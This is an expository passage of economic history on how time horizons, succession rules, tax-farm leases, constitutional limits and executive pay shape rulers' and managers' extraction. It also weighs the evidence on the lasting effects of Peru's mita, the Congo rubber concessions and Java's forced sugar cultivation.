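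Besley and Reynal-Querol's results partly support Hoppe. Countries with weakly constrained hereditary leaders grew about as fast on average as countries with strongly constrained, non-hereditary leaders. Comparing leaders within the same country favours hereditary rule more, because strong constraints then add only about 0.65 points to growth, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. But these results compare hereditary leaders mostly with other weakly constrained rulers, many of them dictators, so they don't show that a country would gain by replacing an elected government with a king.

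### Dictators' sons

Modern dictators seldom have a law of primogeniture to rely on, but some still hand power to their sons. Brownlee (2007), in *Hereditary Succession in Modern Autocracies*, examined 258 dictators who were not monarchs and had ruled for at least three years since the Second World War. He found 22 cases in which a son might have succeeded his father. In seven, the dictator had taken power before his ruling party existed. Five of these dictators groomed a son, and all five sons took office. In the other 15, the party predated the dictator's rule, and only three dictators installed a son.

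Brownlee's explanation is close to Tullock's. Officials who have never chosen a leader together may accept the dictator's son because they fear a power struggle. A party with experience of choosing leaders needs the son less. The sample is small, and a dictator who built his own party may also have been more powerful than one who rose through an existing party.

A son can be a safer heir for a ruler than a brother. In Syria, Hafez al-Assad survived a coup attempt by his brother Rifaat in the early 1980s and later groomed his son Bashar, who took over peacefully in 2000. But inheriting the country did not restrain Bashar. When much of it rebelled in 2011, he bombed Syrian cities to stay in power, and rebels overthrew him in December 2024.

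Grooming a son for power can reassure ministers but still anger people outside the elite. Good Authority reports that some people partly blame the 2011 uprising that removed Egypt's Hosni Mubarak on his plan to pass power to his son.

### How an organisation can look further ahead than its members

An organisation can outlast its present members, and this can give even older members a reason to behave well. In a 1986 paper on cooperation in organisations, the economist Jacques Crémer modelled an organisation in which old members regularly retire and young ones join. Younger members work for the common good because they expect to benefit from the work of others later. If someone shirks, the others stop cooperating. Members in their last period before retirement won't be there to benefit from later cooperation, so they may still shirk.

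Alberto Alesina and Stephen Spear showed in 1988 how a political party could get a politician who will never run again to keep its promises. He may want to ignore them, but that would hurt the party's younger politicians, who still need voters to trust it. They can offer him a reward, to be paid after he leaves office only if he has kept the party's promises.

Suppose the head of a ruling party could steal 30 coins in his last term. If he doesn't, his successor will protect him from prosecution and let him keep his house and staff, which is worth 40 coins to him in the following term. Let δ be the value a ruler places now on a coin received next term. He restrains himself if 40 × δ is at least 30, so δ must be at least 0.75. Looking after him costs his successor 10 coins. The successor will pay if he expects the same treatment when he retires and δ is above 0.25, because 40 × δ is then more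 than 10.

Here δ includes the chance that the party will still be in power next term. With five-year terms and a ρ of 2%, the old leader restrains himself only if that chance is at least 83%, which means a yearly hazard of losing power of at most 3.7%. Even a quite selfish leader near death can restrain himself, but only if he expects the party to last and his successor to keep the bargain. If the members knew which term would be the party's last, nobody would be left to reward the leader who served it. He would have no reason to restrain himself, and by backward reasoning neither would any earlier leader, as with the governor whose final year was known.

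The arrangement restrains members from robbing one another and the organisation, but the organisation can still rob everyone else. A party that expects to rule for a century has reason both to keep its subjects productive and to keep out any competitor who might replace it.

### Succession in ruling parties

Ruling parties can use promotions to give ambitious people a stake in the future, because officials have more reason to support a regime if they can expect a turn in high office. Magaloni (2008) argues in *Credible Power Sharing and the Longevity of Authoritarian Rule* that such parties and regular elections can strengthen the elite's bargaining position against a dictator.

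Mexico's Institutional Revolutionary Party, which ruled from 1929 to 2000, handled succession better than most regimes. For most of that time, its presidents served a single six-year term and then made way for another member of the party. But the party did not fully control what presidents did in their last months. Luis Echeverría expropriated large farms in the state of Sonora less than two weeks before leaving office in 1976, and his successor, José López Portillo, nationalised the country's private banks three months before he left in 1982. Both may have given less weight to the long-term consequences because they were about to leave office, though both also faced economic crises, and the farm seizures followed pressure from landless peasants.

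The Soviet Communist Party never settled who would rule next. Myron Rush observed in *The Khrushchev Succession Problem* that the certainty of a succession crisis influences a dictatorship long before the crisis comes. Nikita Khrushchev's colleagues removed him in 1964, and Leonid Brezhnev, by then his deputy in the party, took his place. Brezhnev kept his colleagues loyal by leaving most of them in their posts. This blocked promotion for younger officials, and between 1982 and 1985 three elderly leaders died in office.

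China's leaders tried to avoid both outcomes after Mao's death. The 1982 constitution limited the president to two consecutive five-year terms, and the party later developed informal retirement ages. Jiang Zemin gave up the party leadership in 2002 and Hu Jintao did so in 2012, although Jiang kept control of the military for another two years. Besley and Reynal-Querol suggest that the party's position resembles the hereditary bargain, in which rulers deliver economic growth in exchange for continued rule. The regular handovers also gave younger officials a reason to wait and older ones some confidence that they could retire safely.

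That confidence weakened before the term limits were abolished. Former members of the party's highest committee had generally been safe from prosecution, but in 2015 a court sentenced one of them, Zhou Yongkang, to life in prison for corruption. Punishing a corrupt official may deter others from stealing, but it also gives powerful people a reason to stay in office if they think only their position protects them.

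In March 2018 China's legislature voted 2,958 to 2 to remove the limit on presidential terms. The limit had never applied to the more powerful posts of party leader and military chairman, but removing it signalled that Xi Jinping did not intend to leave after ten years. He began a third term as party leader in 2022 and as president in 2023 without promoting an obvious successor, and by January 2026 he had still not named an heir. The party expelled one vice-chairman of its military commission, He Weidong, in October 2025. In January 2026 the defence ministry announced an investigation of another vice-chairman, Zhang Youxia, then the country's most senior general.

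These changes probably lengthened Xi's horizon, but they may have shortened those of the officials beneath him. A provincial leader can no longer predict when the top posts will open or which of his patrons will survive. The overlapping-generations argument implies that he will care less about the party's long-term interests and more about protecting himself. Without a designated successor, Xi avoids the crown-prince problem but risks a struggle when he dies or falls ill.

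It is hard to tell whether extraction has increased as a result. Chinese businesses have complained of arbitrary fines and of police from distant provinces seizing their assets, and a law that took effect in May 2025 tried to restrict such practices. But local governments had lost much of their income from land sales when the property market slumped, which would have tempted them to take more from businesses under any rules of succession. Xi's anti-corruption campaign has punished millions of officials, but a ruler could want such a campaign either because he is secure and wants to protect his tax revenue from corrupt officials, or because he is insecure and wants to remove his rivals.

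## Can ownership, pay and legal limits lengthen a dominant actor's horizon?

A ruler can give other people a stake in the future, even though he can't choose how long he will live. He can sell a collector the right to a tax for life rather than for a year, or accept limits on his own power so that lenders will trust him. Company owners do something similar when they pay managers in shares that they must keep for years. Some of these devices make a person look further ahead, while others make it less worthwhile to take from other people. But a device may only make its holder harder to remove, and he may then take more, as the ruler with the palace guard did.

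### Leasing the right to tax

Because early modern governments had few officials, many sold the right to collect a tax. The buyer, called a tax farmer, paid the ruler a fixed sum and kept whatever he collected above it. Rulers often auctioned these rights because they seldom knew what a distant customs post was worth, and bidders usually had a better idea.

*Fiscal Crisis and Institutional Change in the Ottoman Empire and France* (Balla and Johnson, 2009) reports that Ottoman tax farms usually lasted one to three years, and that the sultan could end one early if someone offered more. A tenth of 206 contracts between 1535 and 1620 ended in less than a year. In 1618, four partnerships in turn took over the salt works at Salonica.

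A short lease encourages a tax farmer to take too much. In the earlier tax example, a rate of 80% brings in 53 coins in the first year and a rate of 50% only 42, though the lower rate brings in more once people have adjusted. A farmer with a one-year lease prefers 80% because later farmers will bear the loss. The auction makes this worse, because a bidder who plans to collect 80% can offer up to 53 coins and outbid one who plans to collect 50% and can afford only 42. Most of the extra money goes to the ruler, who may accept less for later leases if he has a war to pay for now. Even where the law fixed the tax rate, a farmer could overvalue a harvest or charge illegal fees.

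### Life-term farms in the Ottoman Empire

In 1695 the Ottoman government began to sell some tax farms for the buyer's lifetime, an arrangement called malikane. According to Sućeska's *Malikana*, the buyer paid three years' fees in advance and then a fixed sum every year. In return he could collect the taxes that had belonged to the state, fine offenders and sell his rights.

A common explanation is that a tax farmer who expected to stay would take better care of the peasants. Karaman and Pamuk (2010), in *Ottoman State Finances in European Perspective, 1500–1914*, mention this reasoning but think the system was really a way to borrow. The advance payment was in effect a loan that the government repaid by giving up future taxes. Sućeska also attributes the change to the need for money. The empire had failed to take Vienna in 1683 and was losing a war against several European powers. Pamuk,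 in *The Evolution Of Fiscal Institutions In The Ottoman Empire, 1500-1914*, describes how the government had already been moving in this direction by lengthening leases, sometimes to five years or more, and demanding more of the price in advance.

A life-term tax farm could still have protected the peasants, whatever the government's motive. Suppose a holder has a discount rate (ρ) of 2% and a 4% yearly chance of dying, which gives him an effective discount rate of 6%. The ruler in the tax example switched from a 50% tax rate to an 80% rate at 11.6%, so the holder chooses the 50% rate. His fixed payment doesn't affect this choice, since he owes it either way. But if he also faces a 6% yearly chance that the sultan will take the farm back, his effective discount rate is 12%, and he chooses the 80% rate.

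That fear was reasonable, because the sultan cancelled the life-term contracts in most provinces in 1714 and reinstated them in 1717 at prices nearly 50% higher. Arslantaş's *Confiscation by the Ruler* finds that sultans confiscated property mainly from office-holders and tax contractors, partly to protect their own share of the revenue. The holders' legal position may also have been weak. *Osmanlı malikâne düzeninin hukuki temelleri*, a study of the system's legal foundations, finds that the empire's chief jurists regarded ordinary tax farming as a void contract. They apparently accepted the life-term version because it served the public interest and followed a custom in Egypt.

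After a war that ended in 1774, the Ottoman government began selling shares in the revenue of particular tax sources to the public. Each share paid a fixed yearly sum for the buyer's life, and Pamuk reports that shares generally sold for six to seven times that sum. By the present-value formula, the buyers' effective discount rate was between 14% and 17%. That rate reflects the chance of dying and what a lender could earn elsewhere, not only the fear of confiscation. But a tax collector who discounted the future that heavily would have chosen the 80% rate.

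People who bought a tax farm for life often left the collecting to others. Many lived in Istanbul and leased out their villages, and the lessees might lease them again. Sućeska describes a captain in Bosnia who held a life-term tax farm at Maglaj and in 1744 leased some of its revenues to another captain for one year. The peasants then faced a collector with a one-year horizon, as they had before 1695. Balla and Johnson report that these secondary collectors generally kept their leases longer than under the old system, so the reform may still have helped somewhat.

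The treasury gained at first. Karaman and Pamuk find that central revenue rose significantly in the first half of the eighteenth century. In *The transformation of the Ottoman fiscal regime*, Ursinus (2012) credits life-term tax farms with helping to balance the budget as long as the empire avoided major wars. But the government also introduced new taxes in those years, so the increase doesn't show that tax farmers were treating peasants better.

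Revenue fell again in the second half of the eighteenth century. When a holder died, the tax farm was supposed to return to the state for resale. But families often kept tax farms for generations, and some holders stopped sending money to Istanbul. The historian Mehmet Genç estimated that only about a third of the taxes collected that century, after expenses, reached the central treasury. Tax farmers, financiers and senior officials kept the rest.

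Some provincial lords grew strong enough to rule independently. Ali Pasha of Yanina, a former bandit, held at least a thousand of the state's revenue estates, conducted his own foreign policy and charged merchants for protection. He had become a stationary bandit in Olson's sense. The government had him killed in 1822. Sultan Selim III had revoked the life-term tax farms in 1793, after failing to get a loan from Morocco or Europe, and put the taxes back on short leases. Life-term farms later returned in a restricted form.

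Malikane probably lengthened some holders' horizons, but there is much clearer evidence that it made them harder to remove. A family that expects to keep a district for generations has a reason to avoid overtaxing its peasants, but it has just as much reason to withhold revenue from the sultan.

French tax farmers protected themselves by organising. Between 1598 and 1655, 26 of the 68 largest tax farms had their leases broken. After 1661 the finance minister, Jean-Baptiste Colbert, combined the farms and leased them to a group of financiers who became the Company of General Farms. The king could easily rob one farmer and find another, but he couldn't easily replace a company that supplied so much of his credit. From 1681 to 1789 its financiers lost their rights only once, during John Law's financial experiments between 1716 and 1720.

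Balla and Johnson argue that French law made it easier for investors to pool their money, while Ottoman inheritance law and religious trusts made it harder. They treat the rising price of the French leases as evidence that the tax farmers felt more secure, though better administration under Colbert could also have raised it. The company made it harder for the king to take from tax farmers, but it did little to stop the king or the tax farmers from taking from taxpayers. Its protected position later left Louis XVI with fewer options for resolving his financial crisis.

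### England after 1688

A king who can break any promise has trouble borrowing, even if he intends to repay. Suppose lenders can earn 5% safely elsewhere and believe there is an 8% chance each year that the king will repudiate the whole debt. They will demand about 14% interest, because 1.05 / 0.92 is about 1.14. If they think the chance is 1%, they will accept about 6%. A king who could make default difficult for himself would therefore pay much less interest.

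Douglass North and Barry Weingast argued in *Constitutions and Commitment* (1989) that limits placed on the English crown after the revolution of 1688 made it more likely to repay its lenders. The Stuart kings had forced wealthy subjects to lend to them, and in 1672 Charles II had suspended payment on more than £1 million of debt. After 1688, the crown needed Parliament's consent to raise taxes, Parliament met every year, and the king soon lost the power to dismiss judges at will. Parliament could also threaten to remove a king who broke the rules, since its supporters had executed Charles I and driven out James II within living memory. Many members of Parliament were wealthy and stood to gain if the state repaid its lenders.

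Government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697. The government paid 14% on long-term loans in the early 1690s, between 6% and 8% by the end of the decade, and 3% by the 1730s. North and Weingast took the growth in lending and the fall in interest rates as evidence that lenders trusted the new arrangement. They also thought the arrangement made private property safer and so prepared the way for industrial growth.

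Gregory Clark disputed that wider claim in 1996. He studied returns on land and other private property in England from 1540 to 1800. Those returns should have fallen if property had become much safer, but he found no visible change after 1688 and concluded that English property had been fairly secure long before then. His evidence is less relevant to government loans, because a king might respect his subjects' property and still fail to repay his lenders.

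Nathan Sussman and Yishay Yafeh (2006) found that interest rates on British government debt stayed high and unstable for about four decades after the revolution and rose during wars. The rates moved with Dutch ones, which suggests that some of their decline came from cheaper credit across Europe. Britain also did not borrow more cheaply than some countries whose rulers faced fewer limits. Sussman and Yafeh concluded that institutional reform does not lower a government's borrowing costs in the short run.

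The size of the debt is harder to dismiss. War made the English government want to borrow far more, but earlier kings had also fought wars and could not have raised £16 million in nine years. Lenders apparently trusted Parliament enough to lend much more, but not enough to accept low interest rates straight away. David Stasavage later found that borrowing costs depended on which party was in power, and fell when the Whigs, whose supporters included many lenders, had firm control.

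The limits on the crown worked mainly by giving it more to lose from default. They may not have made any king more patient, and they did not reduce what the state took from everyone but its lenders. Tax revenue nearly doubled during the war years of the 1690s, and taxes on goods such as beer and salt fell on many people who had no vote. Some of that money paid for defence, so not all of it was extraction. Still, a government's promise to lenders is a poor guide to how it will treat taxpayers.

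### Why a ruler might want supporters who can punish him

A king might accept limits on his power because he needs soldiers as well as loans. In *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State*, Myerson (2008) models a ruler who promises to reward the captains who fight for him but is tempted to cheat them once he has won. If nobody could punish him for cheating, no captain would believe his promises, and he would have to fight alone.

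Suppose a ruler collects 100 coins a year and faces a 20% chance each year that a challenger will attack. The challenger brings ten captains, and the ruler's chance of winning equals his share of all the captains in the battle. Fighting costs each captain the equivalent of five coins. Everyone has a discount rate of 5%. The captains demand enough yearly pay to make the fighting worthwhile:

| | Ten captains | Twenty captains |
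|---|---|---|
| Ruler's chance of winning a battle | 50% | 67% |
| Pay for each captain | 2.5 | about 1.9 |
| Coins left for the ruler each year | 75 | 62.5 |
| Ruler's yearly hazard of losing power | 10% | 6.7% |
| Value of the throne to the ruler | 500 | 536 |

Each captain accepts less pay in the larger army because he is more likely to win and keep being paid. The ruler would do better with twenty captains, but he can't credibly promise to keep them all. If each captain knew only how he himself was treated, the ruler could secretly stop paying six of them. He would save about 11 coins a year, his hazard would rise only to 8.3%, and the throne would be worth 553 coins to him. The captains can foresee this, so they don't believe they will fight in an army of twenty. In this example, ten is the most he can credibly promise to keep.

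The solution is a court where the captains meet regularly. If the ruler cheats one of them, the others find out and refuse to fight for him. He could then keep all 100 coins a year, but only until the next challenger arrived. That is worth 400 coins to him, while paying all twenty captains is worth 536, so he pays them. Giving his supporters the power to bring him down lengthens his expected time in power from 10 years to 15.

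Rivals can also form courts and bring larger armies, which would reduce this advantage. The court protects only its members. The captains' total pay, which comes out of taxes, rises from 25 coins to 37.5. As with the palace guard, whether other people gain from the ruler's longer horizon depends on whether the challengers are foreign invaders or overtaxed peasants.

A legal limit can also leave a ruler with less to seize. *Taxing Capital to Protect It* (Lukyanov and Ly, 2026) models a ruler who can't touch the public budget that ordinary taxes go into, but can seize what investors have left after tax. Suppose a mine earns 100 coins and the ruler's reputation with investors is worth 75 coins to him. If the tax is 20 coins, he seizes the remaining 80, which is worth more to him than his reputation. If the tax is 30 coins, he leaves the remaining 70 alone, so investors are better off with the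 higher tax because they keep 70 coins instead of none. In the model, a higher tax can raise investment for this reason, but only under certain conditions. A more patient ruler can resist larger temptations because his future reputation matters more to him. But the model assumes the budget is protected and doesn't explain how anyone stopped the ruler from raiding it.

### Paying a politician to behave

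Citizens can restrain a selfish politician by promising him future income that he will lose if he steals. Suppose they produce 100 coins a year, and he could take all 100 once before they removed him for good. If they instead pay him x coins this year and every year after, keeping his office is worth x / (1 − δ) to him, where δ is his discount factor. If δ is 0.95, five coins a year are enough to stop him stealing. If δ is 0.8, he needs 20. A politician who fears a coup has a lower δ, so citizens must pay him more to restrain him.

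*Markets Versus Governments* (Acemoglu, Golosov and Tsyvinski, 2006) finds that such a bargain at first holds production back. When citizens produce more, the politician can steal more, so they have to promise him more. Extra output is therefore worth less to them, and they work and save less than they would if they could trust him.

Citizens can reduce a ruler's temptation to steal by postponing his rewards. A payment due in ten years, unlike one made today, gives him a reason to behave in every year until then. If he is at least as patient as the citizens, the promised payments eventually become large enough that he wouldn't steal even if output were somewhat higher. The citizens then no longer need to hold production back to keep him from stealing. They still have to pay him, but the distortions to work and investment disappear in the long run.

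If he is less patient than the citizens, he gives little weight to distant payments, so relying on them would cost the citizens too much. They pay him sooner instead, which leaves him only just willing to behave. Every increase in output still adds to his temptation, so the distortions never disappear. *Political Economy of Mechanisms*, which the same three economists published in 2008, reaches similar conclusions for politicians whom citizens can vote out of office.

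This reasoning doesn't apply to a ruler whom nobody can remove or otherwise punish. He could take all 100 coins this year and still collect whatever people produced next year, so he wouldn't lose any of his promised income by stealing. Patience would lead him to take less now only if that left people producing more for him to take later, as with Olson's stationary bandit.

In the 2006 version, citizens can punish the ruler by refusing to work, so they don't need to remove him. That threat is much harder to carry out, because everyone would have to give up their own living and each person would gain by leaving the sacrifice to others, as in Olson's argument about revolts. Acemoglu and his co-authors acknowledge that both sides would also have a reason to call off the punishment once it had begun. The threat would fail completely against a ruler who lived off oilfields and foreign workers and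 didn't need his subjects' labour.

Where citizens can carry out their threat, future rewards give a politician more to lose by stealing. The rewards don't make him more patient, so his impatience limits how well they work.

### Managers' pay

Shareholders can usually remove a chief executive and decide how to pay him, so the conditions for this kind of bargain are easier to meet in a company than in a dictatorship. Many companies pay executives partly in shares or options that they can't sell until a set date, when the shares vest. Suppose cutting a research project would raise profit by 10 coins this year but lower it by 20 coins in three years. An executive whose shares vest this year may cut the project and sell before investors notice the damage. If his shares vest in five years, he will still own them when profit falls.

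Alex Edmans, Vivian Fang and Katharina Lewellen found in *Equity Vesting and Investment* (2017) that companies increased their research spending by less in years when more of the chief executive's shares and options vested. In those years, companies were also more likely to beat analysts' profit forecasts by a small margin, as one would expect if executives were trying to support the share price. Boards had usually set the vesting dates several years earlier, so the dates are unlikely to reflect a sudden lack of good projects. But a board could have timed the shares to vest when it expected a large project to end.

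Caroline Flammer and Pratima Bansal (2017) studied about 800 shareholder proposals to link executives' pay to long-term results. They compared companies where a proposal barely passed with companies where one barely failed. The two groups should have been similar before the vote. The companies where a proposal passed became more valuable, invested more in innovation and improved their relations with employees and other groups. These results come from close votes and may not apply to companies where nearly all shareholders agreed.

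Long-term pay seems to lengthen managers' horizons, but only as far as the date they can sell their shares. An executive who knows that date has reason to take what he can just before it, like a governor who knows when he will leave office. Requiring executives to keep shares for some years after they retire reduces this problem.

But a manager who looks further ahead may not charge customers less, especially if contracts keep rivals out, as Google's did. Edmans and his co-authors measured investment, and Flammer and Bansal mainly measured benefits to the company, so neither study shows whether long-term pay reduces what a monopolist takes from its customers.

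### Companies owned by foundations

Some founders give control of a company to a foundation, which usually can't sell it and has no owners seeking a quick profit. This is common in Denmark, where foundations control Carlsberg and the drug maker Novo Nordisk. Steen Thomsen and colleagues found in 2018 that Danish companies owned by foundations borrowed less, replaced their managers less often and survived longer than other companies. In an earlier study, Christa Børsting and Thomsen found that such companies also paid employees better and kept them longer.

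The higher wages are some evidence that these owners take less from the people who depend on them. But founders may be more likely to set up a foundation when their company is already profitable and well run, so the type of owner may not be the cause. These owners replace managers less often, which could mean that they are patient or that they tolerate poor managers.

Novo Nordisk raised the American list price of insulin for years despite having a long-term owner. It cut some of these prices by up to 75% in January 2024, when a rule change in Medicaid, the public health programme for people with low incomes, made high list prices more costly for drug makers. Middlemen had received much of the earlier increase as rebates, so the rise in list price overstates what the company gained.

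Foundation ownership lengthens the owner's horizon and makes the owner almost impossible to replace. In October 2025, Novo Nordisk's foundation disagreed with the company's board about how quickly to change the board's membership. The company's chairman and six other directors agreed to leave, and the foundation's chairman became chairman of the company the following month. Other shareholders had no comparable way to replace the people who ran the foundation.

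## Have extractive arrangements outlived the people who made them?

Succession rules and long contracts can lead an actor to plan a lifetime or two ahead, but some extractive arrangements have lasted far longer than anyone planned. Spain's colonial government began drafting Andean villagers to work in its mines in 1573, and the draft was still law in 1812, about eight generations later.

### How the mining draft worked

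The draft, known as the mita, sent men to the silver mines of Potosí, in what is now Bolivia, and to Huancavelica in Peru, which supplied the mercury refiners needed to separate silver from ore. Dell (2010), in *The Persistent Effects of Peru's Mining Mita*, explains that the government wanted to restore silver production to its 1550s level. Free workers had done the mining then, but epidemics had since killed many of them and pushed up wages.

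More than 200 indigenous communities had to send a seventh of their adult men at a time, so in principle each man served one year in seven. The quotas were 14,181 men for Potosí and 3,280 for Huancavelica. Some men travelled up to 1,000 kilometres to reach mines more than 4,000 metres above sea level. The communities' own leaders had to deliver the men or pay enough silver to hire replacements. In return, the authorities let these leaders keep some of the surplus that large landowners would otherwise have taken. The conscripts earned much less than they needed to live on, and their home villages made up the difference.

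Francisco de Toledo, the viceroy who set up the draft, tried to preserve the native population so that it could keep supplying workers. He had reason to think ahead, because earlier Spanish mining in the Caribbean had wiped out much of the native population there. He had officials count the people and estimate how many workers the mines needed, and he kept to an existing rule that a labour draft could take no more than a seventh of a community's men at once. The government also discouraged Spaniards from founding haciendas, estates with their own resident workers, in the drafted districts. Landowners would have competed with the mines for labour, and villagers who kept their land could help support the conscripts.

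Abad and Maurer (2025), in *The long shadow of history*, studied 500 indigenous settlements across modern Peru. Some were subject to the mita and some to the encomienda, which gave individual Spaniards the right to labour and tribute. The population of settlements under forced labour fell relative to the others for about a century and then recovered.

The mining draft remained law for 239 years, but it supplied fewer and fewer men. Abad and Maurer (2025), in *The arm of history is long, but not always strong*, describe how people avoided it. The draft applied only to natives of a community, so a man could escape it by moving to another one. Some communities reported suspiciously many baby girls, who would never have to serve, and the people of Jauja refused to go. Others paid silver instead of serving, and some mine owners kept the money rather than hiring workers. In 1692 the viceroy cut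 the quota for Potosí to about 4,000.

Abad and Maurer consider the draft to have been barely enforced by the time Spain abolished it, but Dell's evidence suggests that it still had force in southern Peru. Records from the seventeenth to the early nineteenth century show that communities there mainly sent men rather than silver, and in a 1689 census the ratio of men to women was 22% lower in drafted districts than in exempt ones.

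### Two sides of a boundary

Dell examined whether the draft still affected living standards two centuries after it ended. She compared districts on either side of the drafted area's boundary, along a stretch in southern Peru where the elevation is the same on both sides. Just before the draft began, officials had assessed how much tribute each community could afford, and their assessments were also similar on both sides.

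Income might still change gradually across the region, for example with distance from the markets of Potosí. Dell controlled for location in three ways and looked for a sudden change at the boundary. These are her estimates for districts within 50 kilometres of it, using a household survey from 2001 and the heights of about 100,000 schoolchildren in 2005:

| Control for location | Household consumption in drafted districts | Children with stunted growth in drafted districts |
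|---|---|---|
| Longitude and latitude | 28% lower | 8.7 percentage points more |
| Distance to Potosí | 28% lower | 7.8 percentage points more |
| Distance to the boundary | 20% lower | 6.4 percentage points more |

Dell summarises the effects as about 25% lower consumption and about six percentage points more stunting, in a region where 40% of children were stunted. The estimates in the first row are less certain than the others. The consumption estimate is not statistically significant, and the stunting estimate is significant only at the 10% level. The consumption survey covered 52 of these districts, while the height data covered 185.

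Dell attributes the gap partly to the government's efforts to protect its labour supply. She estimates that by 1689 the draft had reduced the number of haciendas by about 11 per district, leaving drafted districts with only one on average. Elsewhere, large landowners held secure titles from the seventeenth century onwards. They stood to gain from roads and had the political connections to get them built. By the early 2000s, paved roads reached 40% of the exempt districts in the region but only 18% of the drafted ones.

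The villagers' land became less secure once the mines no longer needed conscripts. In 1821 Peru abolished communal landholding, the main form in drafted districts, without giving peasants enforceable titles. Landowners later went to court to claim peasants' fields as "abandoned", or used violence to force peasants to sell. Peasants in these districts rebelled repeatedly in the 1910s and 1920s. If Dell is right, the mining draft had left the villagers exposed to a second extractive arrangement, run by different people.

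She argues that the haciendas' owners shielded workers from a highly extractive state while pursuing their own interests. She is therefore comparing two kinds of extraction, and the comparison doesn't show how villagers would have fared on small farms with secure titles.

Damage that has lasted for two centuries may still be reversible. Agüero and Campanario (2023) find that the disadvantage of living in a formerly drafted district grew over the following two decades. But cash transfers to Peru's poorest households eliminated this disadvantage among the youngest and the poorest households, although the government had not designed the programme to compensate for the mita.

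### What happened in between

Unlike Dell, Abad and Maurer find that the effects of forced labour had mostly disappeared before the colonial period ended. They find no lasting effect on population, landownership, literacy, roads or lights at night (a rough measure of economic activity).

Abad and Maurer think Dell put many communities on the wrong side of the boundary between drafted and exempt areas. She identified the colonial provinces that had to supply conscripts and matched them to modern districts. But a colonial province consisted of the members of particular communities, wherever they lived, and its limits changed as they moved. When Abad and Maurer traced individual settlements instead, they found drafted and exempt communities mixed together, with no clear boundary.

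Random mistakes of this kind would make the two sides look more alike than they really were, so they would not create a gap. The objection is more serious if Dell's boundary follows some other difference between provinces, because her estimates would then reflect that difference. The two studies also measured different things. Abad and Maurer did not look at consumption or children's height, and lights at night are a poor guide to income among subsistence farmers.

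Abad and Maurer also challenge Dell's explanation. Her sources on banditry and unrest cover only places inside the boundary, so they can't show that exempt districts were more peaceful. Using her boundary, Abad and Maurer reproduced her result for education, but they could not reproduce her result for roads with different data. They know of no historian who claims that haciendas made their tenants better off. By their account, Dell criticised their historical data and disagreed with their interpretation, and they revised the paper in response before publishing it.

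Migration makes both studies harder to interpret. Carpio and Guerrero (2016), in *Migration as a channel of persistence*, found 47% fewer surnames in drafted districts than in exempt ones, which they interpret as a trace of past migration. Dell's figures for 1689 also suggest migration, since 52.5% of people in exempt districts had ancestors whom the government had assigned to live somewhere else, compared with 35% in drafted districts. If healthier or more skilled people were more likely to flee, their departure could explain part of today's gap.

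Migrants could also have spread the damage. Abad and Maurer acknowledge that forced labour may have harmed Peru as a whole, for example by strengthening discrimination against indigenous people. Comparing districts within Peru would miss any harm they all shared.

The historian Gareth Austin uses the phrase "compression of history" to criticise studies that link a distant cause to a present-day outcome and skip the centuries between. Arroyo Abad and Maurer (2021), in *History Never Really Says Goodbye*, credit such studies with bringing history into the mainstream of social science but argue that some have overcorrected for its earlier neglect. In Peru, those centuries included land seizures, a national land reform that began in 1969 and a good deal of road building. An explanation of a lasting gap would need to show how it persisted through all of these.

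### Rubber in the Congo and sugar in Java

King Leopold II of Belgium ruled the Congo Free State as his personal colony from 1885 to 1908. He gave private companies the sole right to collect wild rubber in large areas. The companies set quotas, used violence against villages that missed them, and made local chiefs help enforce the quotas. In 1892, one company, ABIR, received its rights for 30 years, which gave it a reason to preserve the rubber vines. But its agents earned commission on the rubber they collected, and collectors often destroyed vines to meet their quotas. By 1906, the company had exhausted much of its forest and handed the territory back to the state.

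Lowes and Montero (2021), in *Concessions, Violence, and Indirect Rule*, compared places on either side of the concessions' borders, which officials had drawn arbitrarily. People inside the former concessions have less education, less wealth and worse health than people just outside them. Their village chiefs provide fewer public goods, and are less likely to have been elected and more likely to have inherited the position. The harm has outlasted the companies and their rubber quotas, and chiefs there are still less accountable to their villages.

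Lowes and Montero also found that people inside the former concessions, though worse off in other ways, trust each other more and are more willing to share income. They may have learned to rely on one another because they could not rely on their chiefs, though surveys taken a century later can't establish that.

From 1830, the Dutch colonial government forced peasants in Java to grow sugar and other export crops. *The Development Effects of the Extractive Colonial Economy* (Dell and Olken, 2017) compares the areas around the factories that processed the cane with other places where the Dutch could plausibly have built them. Today the areas near the old factories have more industry and better infrastructure, and their people are richer and better educated. The paper also compares villages on either side of the boundary of each factory's catchment area. The villages that were forced to grow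 cane now have more village-owned land and more schools.

Forced sugar growing had ended by the 1890s, and Indonesia later became independent, so neither the arrangement nor its Dutch beneficiaries lasted. The roads, railways, factory towns and village land remained. In MIT's *The complex effects of colonial rule in Indonesia*, Olken stresses that the study does not present Dutch rule as a net benefit to the people who lived under it. At its height, forced cultivation supplied about a third of the Dutch government's revenue. That money left Java as a whole, so comparing two parts of Java can't measure the loss to both.

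The difference between the two colonies may lie in what the extractors had to build. Cane spoils soon after cutting, so the Dutch needed mills, roads and workers close to the fields, and other businesses could use these later. The rubber companies needed little more than baskets and guns. Extraction in Peru created a great city, Potosí, but it was hundreds of kilometres from many of the villages that supplied the men.

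Forced labour may also have left behind useful government. Faguet, Matajira and Sánchez (2025), in *Encomienda, the colonial state, and long-run development in Colombia*, find that Colombian municipalities with encomiendas in 1560 are now richer and better educated than those without, and collect more tax. They attribute this largely to the local governments that grew up around the encomiendas, even though the institution killed many indigenous people and drove others from their homes. Spaniards may also have claimed encomiendas in places that already had good prospects, so the finding depends heavily on the study's adjustments for population and geography.

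### Maps and coincidences

These studies all compare places, and coincidence is hard to rule out because nearby places tend to have similar soil, trade, customs and income. If an old institution covered one part of a country and that part is now poor, counting every village as separate evidence makes the link between the two look more certain than it is.

Kelly (2019), in *The standard errors of persistence*, replaced the historical variables in 27 prominent studies with random patterns in which nearby places had similar values. In most of the studies, the random patterns often fitted the modern data better than the real history did.

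Conley and Kelly (2024), in *The Standard Errors of Persistence*, use a simulation to explain the problem. They scattered 250 imaginary towns across a square and gave them two unrelated variables, each varying smoothly from place to place. An ordinary statistical test should give a significant result about 5% of the time, but it gave one in 38% of the simulations. They then retested 30 studies, allowing for broad geographical trends and for the similarity of neighbouring places. Only two still had results significant at the 5% level.

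Dell's was one of the 30. Conley and Kelly retested her estimate for consumption, using the version that controls for distance to the boundary. Its p-value, the chance of finding a gap at least that large if the draft had no effect, was originally about 0.001. It rose to 0.32 when they added a simple control for longitude and latitude. With their preferred method, it was between 0.06 and 0.19, depending on how many regions they divided the data into.

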